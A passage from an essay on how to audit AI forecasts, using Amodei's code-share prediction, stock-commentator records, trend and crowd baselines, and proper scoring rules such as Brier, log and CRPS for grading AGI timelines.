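| Google, new code | No: 50% in fall 2025 | 75% in April 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic, all merged code | No: about 50% in October 2025 | More than 80% in May 2026 | Redwood Research; Anthropic |
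| Anthropic, merged code on some teams | Probably: around 90% on a minority of teams | 100% for some engineers in January 2026 | Redwood Research; Nolan |
| Anthropic, all useful code, including one-off scripts | Unclear: probably closer to 90% than 50% | – | Redwood Research |

So the prediction was wrong on the readings most listeners would have had in mind. It was right only for some teams at one of the companies most likely to use AI heavily, and possibly for a very broad definition of code. Amodei deserves some credit for getting the direction right. AI's share of merged code at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025, and many people would have thought even 50% absurd. In October 2025 Redwood Research guessed that AI's share at Anthropic would reach 90% 9 to 15 months after the prediction. The figure for May 2026, 14 months after it, was "more than 80%", so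 even this revised estimate may have been slightly early.

The second claim can't be graded as a yes-or-no prediction because "we may be in a world" is compatible with any outcome. The auditor should record it as ungradeable rather than as a miss. If the forecaster had said "will", the claim would have been wrong about Anthropic's merged code, unless "essentially all" can mean a share not far above 80%.

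Amodei's own assessment of the prediction changed as he retold it. In September 2025, according to Redwood Research, he put the share at Anthropic at "70, 80, 90%". The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then limited this to "many teams" when Benioff pressed him. In the interview with Patel, he said the prediction had been about lines of code and had come true "at least at some places". He also thought he had made it eight or nine months earlier, but it had been closer to eleven. These changes aren't necessarily dishonest, since people misremember what they said. But "lines" and "some places" weren't in the original, and an auditor who accepted them would be grading an easier prediction. Auditors should therefore code a statement from the transcript and record later clarifications separately.

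After the deadline, The Information, a technology news outlet, asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude put AI's share at about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of code that reaches production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence for either number, but the gap between them shows how much AI's share depends on which code is counted.

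Someone who took "writing the code" to mean doing the work would want a different measure. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, gives several reasons why lines of code could overstate AI's contribution, including that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function, or produce large amounts of code that is barely worth having. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic accepts that lines of code are an imperfect measure, and that Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, people were still writing 1.6 times as much as before. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That is far below Claude's share of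 the code, though both figures could be accurate.

### How the AI Prophecy Index grades

The AI Prophecy Index applies a looser method to its 56 predictions. Of these, 22 are by Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, 22 are by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm, and 12 are by Ajeya Cotra. Each entry has a short paraphrase of the prediction, an AI-assisted assessment, and a warning to check the linked source. The Index's stated policy is to call a prediction right or wrong only when the public record is specific enough. In spring 2026, ten of the entries included an explanation of how the Index had scored them, and all ten read as confirmations.

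Two of them don't hold up. Aschenbrenner predicted that major technology companies would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. The Index marks this as confirmed because Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses have a combined revenue of more than $270 billion. But much of what these businesses sell is ordinary storage and computing. About 37% of the total would have to come from AI to reach $100 billion, and the entry gives no estimate of the share. It includes a caveat that the companies may not report AI revenue separately. The prediction may well have come true, but this evidence doesn't show that it did. The paraphrase also doesn't specify whether the companies had to reach $100 billion together or individually, which would be much harder.

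Aschenbrenner also predicted a $100 billion training cluster, a single installation of computers for training AI, by about 2028. The Index marks this as confirmed because the Stargate project had already spent more than $100 billion. But Stargate has several sites, and the entry ends with a note that it remains to be seen whether any single cluster reaches that scale. The Index should have left the prediction open, since it was about a single cluster and its deadline was still about two years away.

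Another of the ten confirmations is for the claim that no major AI laboratory has committed a specific amount of computing power or labour to safety work at the most critical stage of AI development. This claim describes the present and could be an important criticism of the laboratories, but as a forecast it only predicts that nothing will change, and it has no deadline.

The Index doesn't always favour the forecaster, and it doesn't confirm Shulman's claim that AI would raise researchers' productivity by 50% to 200%, for example. But both of the doubtful verdicts favour the forecaster. In each case, the assessor looked for evidence that things were moving in the predicted direction, found plenty, and didn't check it against the exact claim.

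### A coding sheet

It would help to write down the exact claim before looking for evidence. An auditor could do this with a coding sheet that has seven fields. For Amodei's first claim, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quotation | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", with a link to the archived transcript |
| Date | March 10, 2025 |
| Event | AI writes at least 90% of new code by professional developers |
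| Measure | Share of merged lines, from the largest available survey |
| Deadline | September 10, 2025 |
| Probability | None stated |
| Ambiguity grade | B |

The ambiguity grade could have three levels. Grade A means the statement has one reasonable reading. Grade B means the coder had to fill a gap with a standing rule, such as "use the latest date in a range" or "if the forecaster names no company, assume the whole industry". The auditor should publish the verdict under that rule and mention any other reasonable reading that would reverse it. Grade C means the statement can't be graded, as with Amodei's "may". Conditional predictions can get an A or a B, but they stay unscored unless the condition is met.

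The probability field should stay empty unless the forecaster gave a number. Redwood Research suggested that Amodei's "three to six months" implied a median of about four and a half months, and therefore perhaps a 65% chance within six. This is a sensible guess, but Amodei didn't give that number and could reasonably object to being scored on it.

Two people should fill in the sheet separately, without knowing how the prediction turned out. This is easiest if they do it within a few days of the statement, before anyone knows the outcome. For older predictions, the auditor can remove the forecaster's name and choose people who don't follow the field, although few people may be able to understand a prediction about AI benchmarks without knowing what happened next. Redwood Research's definition of "code" for Amodei's prediction is careful and fair, but its author wrote it seven months after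 the prediction and had expected the prediction to fail. Even a scrupulous person can't be sure they would have chosen the same definition in March, when Amodei made the prediction.

The auditor should then publish how often the coders agreed, corrected for chance. A common statistic for this is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders go through 100 statements, each calls 80 of them ungradeable, and they agree on 74. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, which is poor. If they agreed on 94, it would be about 0.81. A low kappa means that the rules need work before anyone is scored under them. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the coders are right,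 because they may share a bias. When they disagree about what a statement predicted, the auditor shouldn't settle on a compromise reading, because the disagreement is good evidence that the statement is ambiguous.

### Precise forecasters and vague ones

One objection is that this grading punishes forecasters for being specific. Amodei gave a number and a date, and critics have held them against him since. If he had said only that AI was about to transform programming, he would have no miss on his record and could now claim to have been right. Redwood Research worried that its post would discourage specific predictions, and promised to praise AI company heads who make them.

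The objection is correct about hit rates on their own. CXO Advisory's final report doesn't give the number of forecasts it threw out as too vague, so a reader can't tell whether a commentator with a good score usually made clear forecasts or made only a few that happened to come true. Bailey and colleagues give vague forecasts half weight, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a vague forecast can still earn credit for coming true.

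Publishing the share of ungradeable statements for each forecaster would help more. Suppose two forecasters each make 20 predictions. The first is precise, so 18 can be graded, and ten of those are right, a hit rate of 56%. The second is vague, so only four can be graded, and three of those are right, a hit rate of 75%. The auditor can put these rates in context by adding the range each could have had if every prediction had been gradeable. The precise forecaster's range is 50% to 60%, depending on whether the two ungraded predictions were wrong or right. The vague forecaster's range is 15% to 95%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing about that forecaster's accuracy.

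The auditor should label a vague statement ungradeable only if it was presented as a prediction. Counting every vague statement as a miss would be simpler, but people are entitled to speculate, and an essay about what AI might do to education isn't a failed forecast. The auditor could also write to the forecaster before the deadline to ask what a prediction meant. Many newsletter editors created model portfolios at least partly because Hulbert was grading them, so some AI forecasters might respond to grading too. Others will see that a vague prediction still can't be proved wrong, and a high ungradeable share will deter them only if their audience minds.

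## Comparing forecasters with a simple baseline

A hit rate means little until the auditor knows how often someone with no skill would have been right on the same questions. For example, someone with no skill could predict every month that the best AI model will score at least as well as last month's best, and would nearly always be right.

CXO Advisory's newer grades show how much the comparison matters. By December 2, 2026, it had counted 1,222 stock market predictions made since 2022, and 42% were right. Someone who had said "stocks will go higher" on each of the same dates would have been right 62% of the time under the same rules, so the forecasters did worse than a comparison with a coin toss would suggest.

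### Adjusting for stance

CXO Advisory also gives the hit rates that stance alone would have earned, which are 62% for bullish calls and 23% for bearish ones. They add up to less than 100%, presumably because a small rise counts as a miss for both sides. An auditor can use them to estimate what each commentator would have scored with the same mix of calls and no other information:

expected hit rate = 62% × share of bullish calls + 23% × share of bearish calls

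Here are the results for seven of the 21 commentators with a grade, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Commentator | Calls | Bullish | Expected | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Yardeni | 51 | 78% | 53% | 71% | +17 |
| Lance Roberts | 40 | 18% | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Ryan Detrick | 79 | 82% | 55% | 57% | +2 |
| Gary Kaltbaum | 139 | 49% | 42% | 42% | 0 |
| Jeremy Grantham | 52 | 0% | 23% | 19% | −4 |
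| Louis Navellier | 48 | 90% | 58% | 46% | −12 |
| Tom Lee | 74 | 93% | 59% | 43% | −16 |

Adjusting for stance reverses the order of Lee and Grantham. Lee was right more than twice as often as Grantham, but he got only 32 of 74 calls right, when his stance alone would have given him about 44. Grantham got 10 of 52 right, when his stance alone would have given him 12. CXO Advisory gives Roberts a D and Detrick a B, but Roberts did better than Detrick when each is compared with what his outlook alone would have given him.

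The reversal is easy to overinterpret. Grantham never made a bullish call and Lee made only about five that weren't bullish, so neither was really trying to tell good periods from bad ones. Their gaps mostly reflect which dates they spoke on and how far ahead they looked. An auditor with the full data could compute the 62% and 23% separately for each person's dates and horizons, and anyone who was always bullish would then get a gap of exactly zero. The adjustment is more informative for people like Yardeni and Roberts, who sometimes changed their minds.

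Stance explains nearly all of the group's accuracy. The records of the 21 people contain 1,046 calls, about 47% of them bullish. Stance alone would have made 41% of the calls correct, which matches the group's actual accuracy. The group did worse than a forecaster who was always bullish because its members so often expected the market to do badly.

CXO Advisory compares the current outlook of its best and worst commentators on a scale from 0 (totally bearish) to 100 (totally bullish). On December 2, the four with an A or B averaged 63, and the 12 with a D or F averaged 44. Being bullish is part of what earned the top four their grades, so the gap is weaker evidence that stocks will rise than it seems.

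An auditor should publish the raw rate as well as the adjusted one, because the adjustment discounts a real mistake. Grantham expected the market to do badly, and followers who stayed out of stocks missed its gains. But a stance that never changes is closer to one judgment than to 52, and the market could favor the opposite stance over the next few years. In CXO Advisory's older grading, which covered two crashes, Grantham was right 44% of the time.

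### The same idea in newsletter returns

Newsletter auditors had the same problem with returns. A letter that recommends keeping half one's money in cash will trail a rising market even if its timing is excellent, and will beat a crashing market even if its timing is poor. Graham and Harvey therefore compared each letter with a passive portfolio whose returns swung just as much, a method called volatility matching. If a letter's yearly swings were about 8% and the market's were about 16%, the passive portfolio was always half stocks and half cash.

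The S&P 500 returned 15.8% a year, and an equal mix of all the newsletters trailed it by 4.9 points after trading costs. But the mix had about half the market's volatility, and it trailed a passive portfolio of equal volatility by only 1.5 points a year. Most of the raw gap came from holding less stock, much as most of the gap between the commentators and the permanent optimist came from the commentators being bearish.

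Graham and Harvey also did the comparison the other way round, scaling each letter up until it was as volatile as the market. They did this to compare letters with each other, because beating a passive portfolio by one point is more impressive for a cautious letter than for a volatile one. This adjustment helps cautious letters, but 183 of the 237 letters still fell short, compared with 200 on the first measure.

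### When "faster" looks like skill

A run of fast progress is the equivalent of a bull market for AI forecasters. During one, anyone who always predicts faster progress than people expect will look skilled.

Cotra, for example, published her forecasts for 2026 in January on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and several people whose views she respected told her they were probably somewhat too bullish. By mid-August, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). A commentator who had answered every forecast with "faster" would have looked better informed than she was. But progress in mathematics was far ahead of her expectations, while progress in logistics and video was roughly on schedule. Predicting that difference in January would have taken some skill.

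The same commentator would have done worse a year earlier. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on AI companies' revenue.

An auditor can adjust for this stance much as for a bullish one. Suppose 20 questions ask whether some measure of AI will finish the year above its past trend, and the answer is yes for 14. One forecaster says yes to all 20 and gets 70% right. Another says yes to ten and no to ten, and gets nine of the yeses and five of the noes right, which is also 70%. Always saying yes would score 70% and always saying no would score 30%, so an even mix has an expected score of 50%. The second forecaster beat the score expected from their stance by 20 points, and the first matched theirs.

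This requires deciding what "faster" is faster than, and there are at least three reasonable baselines.

### No change

The simplest baseline is a forecast of no change from the day it is made. It is a fair comparison for quantities without a clear direction, such as public opinion, where it can be surprisingly hard to beat. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the median forecast in a 2025 survey on the future of AI was less accurate than this baseline on how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem.

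For benchmark scores, a forecast of no change is too easy to beat. If the best score rises by 14 points, every forecast of a rise between zero and 28 points is closer to the truth than a forecast of no change. A forecaster can therefore build an impressive record by choosing quantities that are almost certain to rise.

On yes-or-no questions, predicting "no change" usually means predicting that the event won't happen. A sceptic who denies a long list of extreme claims, such as that AI will run a government by next summer, will therefore have a nearly perfect hit rate but do no better than the baseline. An auditor who publishes only hit rates will reward sceptics for choosing claims that are easy to reject.

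### The trend continues

The second baseline extends the measured trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index is suitable because it combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 models that had set a new record on release. Using data from September 1, 2026, the line puts the best score at 168 on November 12, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. A forecaster who claimed in September that AI was about to outpace the trend should have been willing to predict a score above 174.

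Epoch AI calls this kind of projection a "naive forecast", but good forecasters often make nearly the same prediction. Cotra's median forecast for the best score of 2026 was 169. The record was 154 when she wrote, and she noted that it had been growing by 15.5 points a year, so the trend gave 169.5. Her forecast was sensible, but it was so close to the baseline that it can't show much skill even if it proves exactly right.

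The trend is a fair baseline when the series is long enough and has no obvious ceiling. It doesn't work for a benchmark where the best model already scores 90%, because a straight line soon passes 100%. It is also fair only for predictions about the thing being measured. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A forecaster who doubts that AI will soon replace office workers hasn't done worse than the trend just because the index went up.

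The auditor's choice of trend line can change the result. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the acceleration in April 2024 instead of September, with rates of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. A single line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the record holder in December 2025 ignores the acceleration and rises about 10.5 points a year. Starting from Cotra's 154, that line reaches 164.5 at the end of 2026, five points below the recent trend. An auditor who wanted a forecaster of fast progress to look good could choose the slower line and call it the long-run trend.

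The baseline also depends on the measure of progress. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures, including METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given success rate. Progress sped up by 90% on the index and by 40% on the time horizon. The auditor should therefore choose the measure, the starting date and the type of curve before seeing any forecasts.

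Index scores can also change after publication. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart, in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it 166 in October 2026. Two points is about seven weeks of progress on the recent trend. The auditor should save the series on the day of the forecast. If the scores of old models later change, the auditor should apply the same change to the forecast and the baseline.

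A trend line leaves out recent news, so forecasters can beat it by waiting for an announcement before they forecast. In December 2024, about a week after Cotra registered her forecasts for 2025, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored around 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The previous best was around 2%, so anyone who made a forecast the next day could easily beat the trend line.

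### The crowd on the same date

The third baseline is what other forecasters expected. It largely keeps forecasters from getting credit for predictions based on public announcements, because the others read those announcements too. It is the strictest of the three baselines and the fairest test of whether someone knows something that others don't.

The baseline has to come from the same date as the forecast. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is a play-money market on the quantity that Cotra forecast. The odds of a score of 175 or more were 33% when people had traded about 20,000 units, and 45% by 28,000 units. Comparing a January forecast with the later odds would penalise the forecaster for not knowing what happened in between.

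The auditor also has to choose which crowd to use as a baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when three groups expected AI to manage 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, and 2037 for the public. A commentator's forecast of 2029 would therefore be later than the superforecasters' median but earlier than the other two. The choice of crowd would hardly have mattered for the same groups' forecasts of how long a task AI could complete at that success rate by the end of 2026, because their medians were all between 3 and 3.5 hours.

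The Manifold market had fewer than 30 traders, so a forecaster could probably push the odds away from their own prediction just before the auditor recorded them. Averaging the odds over the previous week would make this harder. Using odds from before the forecaster publishes also avoids comparing famous people with a crowd that has just copied them. Forecasters can most easily avoid losing to the crowd by repeating its odds, but they get no credit for doing so.

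### The State of AI Report's record

The State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among its 69 graded forecasts, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials.

A partial is a forecast that had the right direction but failed a condition, such as the size of the event. The ten forecasts from 2025 had two hits, five partials and three misses, so they scored 20% if partials count as zero and 45% if they count as half. One partial was the forecast that opposition to data centres would sway elections in 2026. In justifying that grade, the State of AI Report says the effect on the November results was still unresolved at publication, so it would have been better to leave the forecast open.

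The forecasters argue, correctly, that a coin flip is the wrong comparison. They say most of their forecasts are of unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, and that predicting nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". Whether 33 hits is a good result depends on how likely the events were. If they had an average chance of 20%, someone choosing them blindly would expect about 14 hits, and 33 would be superb. If the average chance was 60%, the expected number would be 41, and 33 would be poor.

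The forecasters don't say how unlikely their predicted events were, and their record gives some reason to doubt that the events were very unlikely. Suppose a rival had predicted every year that none of the forecasts would come true. The rival would have been right 36 times out of 69, or 52%, if partly correct forecasts count as failures, and would have scored 43% with half credit for those forecasts. Neither score is especially high, so either the forecasters are very good at finding unlikely events that are about to happen, or many of the events weren't that unlikely.

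Some forecasts could come true in many ways. One forecast from 2025 was that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard". It counted as a hit because Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached first place on a web development leaderboard in July 2026. Suppose people might accept any of 20 leaderboards as major, and each had a 5% chance of a Chinese leader at some point in the year. If the leaderboards were independent, the chance of at least one Chinese leader would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Leaderboards tend to move together, so the true figure would be lower, but the forecast is still much easier to get right than it sounds.

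A baseline would also help compare results across topics. For their forecasts up to 2024, the authors report scores, with half credit, of 75% on industry and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. They conclude that they are better at predicting what AI companies will do than what dealmakers and governments will do. They may be right, but the industry events may also have been more likely to happen. The samples are also tiny, with ten forecasts on industry and four on each of the other topics.

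The forecasters could fix most of this with little effort. Before publishing next year's forecasts, they could ask a group of outsiders for the probability of each event and print the answers beside the forecasts. They could also compare some of the forecasts with a trend baseline. In 2023, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. The forecast was a miss after a year but came true later. A projection of training costs made on the same date would have shown whether they were ahead of the trend or just following it.

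### The skill score

A skill score puts the comparison into one number:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

The skill score works with any error measure where lower is better, including the Brier score for probabilities. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. For hit rates, the auditor can use the share of wrong predictions. Yardeni was wrong 29% of the time, and a baseline using only his stance would have been wrong 47% of the time, which gives him a skill score of about 0.37. The same calculation gives −0.05 for Grantham and −0.40 for Lee.

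Cotra's forecast of AI revenue shows how much a skill score depends on the baseline. In December 2024, she predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would rise from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion within a year. It reached $30.5 billion, and she wrote that she had "completely bombed" the question. Her error was $13.5 billion, while a forecast of no change would have been off by $26 billion, which gives her a skill of 1 − 13.5 / 26, or 0.48. But she had heard that revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year. A baseline forecast of 3.5-fold growth would have predicted $15.75 billion and been off by $14.75 billion, which reduces her skill to 0.08.

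She also suspected that the starting figure was wrong, and that revenue at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. With that starting figure, the baseline of 3.5 times growth would have been $22.4 billion, and her skill would fall to −0.67. Scoring her this way would be unfair, because the survey she answered had supplied the lower figure. The baseline should use only what the forecaster could have known at the time, even if the data later turn out to be wrong.

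Skill scores for single questions can also be misleading. If the best index score of 2026 turns out to be 170, Cotra's forecast of 169 will be off by one point and the trend's 169.5 by half a point. Her skill would be −1, though both forecasts were excellent. The auditor should therefore add up the errors over many questions before dividing. Since billions of dollars can't be added to index points, the auditor must first convert each error to a common scale, for example by dividing it by the typical yearly change in that quantity. The auditor should choose those scales in advance too, because they affect how much each question counts.

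## Scoring probabilities and dates, including AI timelines not yet due

If an event happens, a hit rate counts a 55% forecast and a 95% forecast as equally correct, although they gave readers quite different advice. Scoring rules use the stated probability. They also let an auditor grade a timeline before its date arrives, which matters for AI because many of the predictions people care about most won't come due for years.

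### Three scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happened and 0.8² = 0.64 if it didn't. The auditor averages the scores over many questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. An 80% forecast gets ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is zero.

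The Brier and log scores differ most at the extremes. Suppose an event happens that one person had given 1% and another 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Someone who had said 0% gets a log score of minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. An auditor who uses the log score should therefore announce beforehand how to treat forecasts of 0% or 100%, for example by counting 0% as 0.1%.

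The choice between the Brier score and the log score can change who looks better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% on every coin flip gets a Brier score of 0.125. Another who gives 5% on every rare event but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips gets about 0.10, and looks clearly better. If the second forecaster correctly sorted the coin flips into 18% and 82% chances, the two would have almost the same log score. Much of the public argument about AI concerns events that most people think unlikely, so it makes sense to publish both scores, along with calibration.

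The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is for forecasts of a quantity or a date. It applies the Brier score to every possible threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2029, and it happens in 2028. The three penalties are 0.2² = 0.04, (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, which average 0.07. The exact version uses every moment instead of only the ends of years:

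CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ t])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the event happens by time x, t is when it happened, and the bracketed term is 0 before t and 1 from t onward. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster names a single date with no uncertainty, the CRPS is the length of time between that date and t.

### Why honest forecasts score best

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. It is "strictly proper" if every other report does worse. All three rules above are strictly proper. For the Brier score this takes one line to show. If someone believes the chance is q and reports p, their expected score is

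q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The q(1 − q) term comes from the uncertainty of the event, so forecasters can't change it. They can reduce (p − q)² to zero only by reporting p = q.

Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. The table shows the expected scores of someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. The last column uses the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it.

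| Reported chance | Brier (lower is better) | Log (higher is better) | Plain gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.30 |

Under the plain gap, this person should claim to be certain.

An improper rule can also rank the wrong forecaster first. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) describes a simulation in which five imaginary forecasters predicted when each of 10,000 products would fail. Two forecasters had the same information, but one used it correctly and the other predicted failures too early and within too narrow a range. The CRPS and the log score both ranked the forecaster who used the information correctly first. An improper rule that scores the forecast's probability density without taking its logarithm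 ranked the overconfident one first, and the difference was statistically significant.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In May 2023, Metaculus scored its users' forecasts on 64 yes-or-no AI questions with known outcomes and 88 about quantities or dates (Metaculus, 2023). The "community prediction" is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. The "Metaculus prediction" also takes past accuracy into account and makes the result more extreme, because crowds tend to be too cautious.

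| Forecast | Brier, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Know-nothing baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline is a 50% probability on every yes-or-no question and probability spread evenly over the allowed range on the others. The community's skill score against this baseline was 0.17 on yes-or-no questions and 0.44 on the others.

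Some people called the yes-or-no result close to chance, citing a score of 0.237 on a smaller set of questions. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster does worse than 0.207 on any question whose true chance is between about 30% and 70%. This follows from the q(1 − q) above, so we shouldn't expect scores near zero. But always answering 50% is an easy baseline to beat. If only 30% of the questions had resolved yes, someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, about as well as the community. The sample is also small. In Metaculus's simulations, a perfectly calibrated community would still have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

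The newest comparable figure looks far better, but it doesn't show that forecasts about AI have improved, because it isn't a score for AI questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives the Metaculus community a Brier score of 0.084 on 568 yes-or-no questions, and 0.100 on the 414 of them that it classes as clean. Metaculus's own recent work has mostly measured how well AI systems forecast world events, rather than the accuracy of human forecasts about AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes its quarterly contests between AI systems and professional forecasters.

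Metaculus also has a version of the log score that compares people with each other. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

peer score = 100 × (ln p − ln g)

One convenient way to use the crowd as the baseline is to score each forecast as 100 × ln(p/g), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and g is the geometric mean of the probabilities everyone else gave it. A forecaster who gave 60% when the others' geometric mean was 40% scores 100 × ln 1.5, or about 41.

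All these scores leave out questions that don't have an answer yet. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) covers 111 AI questions with horizons of six months to more than six years. By June 2023, only 69 had resolved unambiguously.

### Writing a timeline as a curve

"AGI by 2027" could mean that AGI is nearly certain by then, that it is more likely than not, or that 2027 is the most likely single year. To score the forecast, the auditor needs F(t), the forecaster's probability that AGI will have arrived by each date t. F(t) never falls as t increases, and it can level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks AGI may never come.

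Journalists have mixed up these meanings. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, criticizes several newspapers for comparing the scenario authors' earlier most likely year with a newer median. In the scenario, AI automates its own development in 2027, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario was published. The most likely year often comes before the median because a long tail of later dates pushes the median past it.

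An auditor shouldn't infer a forecaster's whole probability distribution from a single probability. Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070, for example, is only an estimate that AI Futures Project later made from the 30% chance he had given to human-level AI by 2040.

Asking for a median or other percentiles is also better than asking for an average date. Taggart and colleagues proved that no scoring rule can fairly grade an average date when the audit stops at a fixed time, because the average depends on how the forecaster spread their probability over later years, which the auditor can't observe. A forecaster who gives even a 1% chance to "never" has no finite average.

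### Scoring survival before the event

If AGI hasn't arrived by the audit date, the forecaster's score is ln(1 − F), where F is the probability they gave to AGI arriving by that date. In an audit at the end of 2026, someone who gave 50% scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, and someone who gave 10% scores ln 0.9 = −0.11. If AGI has arrived, the score is the log of the probability the forecaster gave to the period in which it arrived. The auditor can use calendar years as the periods, as long as they are the same for every forecaster.

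Medical statisticians have the same problem when a study ends with some patients still alive, and they call such data "right-censored". *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves that the log score stays strictly proper when extended in this way. So a forecaster who believes in a short timeline can't improve their expected score by reporting a longer one.

Suppose Ada and Ben published these curves at the start of 2026.

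| Year | Ada's chance by year's end | Ben's | Ada's score if AGI still hasn't arrived | Ben's | Ada's score if it arrives that year | Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | 10% | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.69 | −2.30 |
| 2027 | 65% | 15% | −1.05 | −0.16 | −1.90 | −3.00 |
| 2028 | 75% | 20% | −1.39 | −0.22 | −2.30 | −3.00 |
| 2029 | 82% | 25% | −1.71 | −0.29 | −2.66 | −3.00 |
| 2030 | 87% | 30% | −2.04 | −0.36 | −3.00 | −3.00 |

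Ben's lead grows every year that AGI doesn't arrive. At the end of 2027 he is ahead by 0.89. If AGI then arrives in 2028, Ada finishes ahead by 0.69. Someone who had said "never" would have a perfect score of zero until AGI arrived and a score of minus infinity afterwards.

Ben's lead is fair, since Ada gave even odds to something that didn't happen. But readers shouldn't treat an interim ranking as final, and the auditor can help by printing the last two columns next to the current scores. The yearly scores shouldn't be added together, because Ada's −1.39 for 2028 already includes her penalties for 2026 and 2027.

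The auditor must set the audit dates in advance. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models* (2021) shows that this kind of score stays proper only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to when the event would have happened. If an audit loses its funding because AI has stalled and readers have lost interest, its last table will be published when long timelines look most accurate.

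Survival scores also can't separate forecasters who disagree only about later years. If two people gave a 10% chance by the end of 2026, they get the same score of −0.11, even if one has a median of 2035 and the other 2090. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the data can identify the best forecast only for the period someone has been able to observe.

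They also derived a CRPS for unfinished cases, which adds up F² until the event happens. On year-end figures, Ada's penalty at the end of 2028 would be 0.25 + 0.42 + 0.56 ≈ 1.24 and Ben's would be 0.07. The main advantage of the CRPS comes after the event, when it gives credit for being close. The log score uses only the probability on the year when AGI arrived, so a forecaster who put 60% on 2029 and 1% on 2028 gets a terrible score if AGI arrives in December 2028. I would use the log score for interim tables, because it is easy to explain, and add the CRPS once the event has happened.

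### When people dispute whether it has arrived

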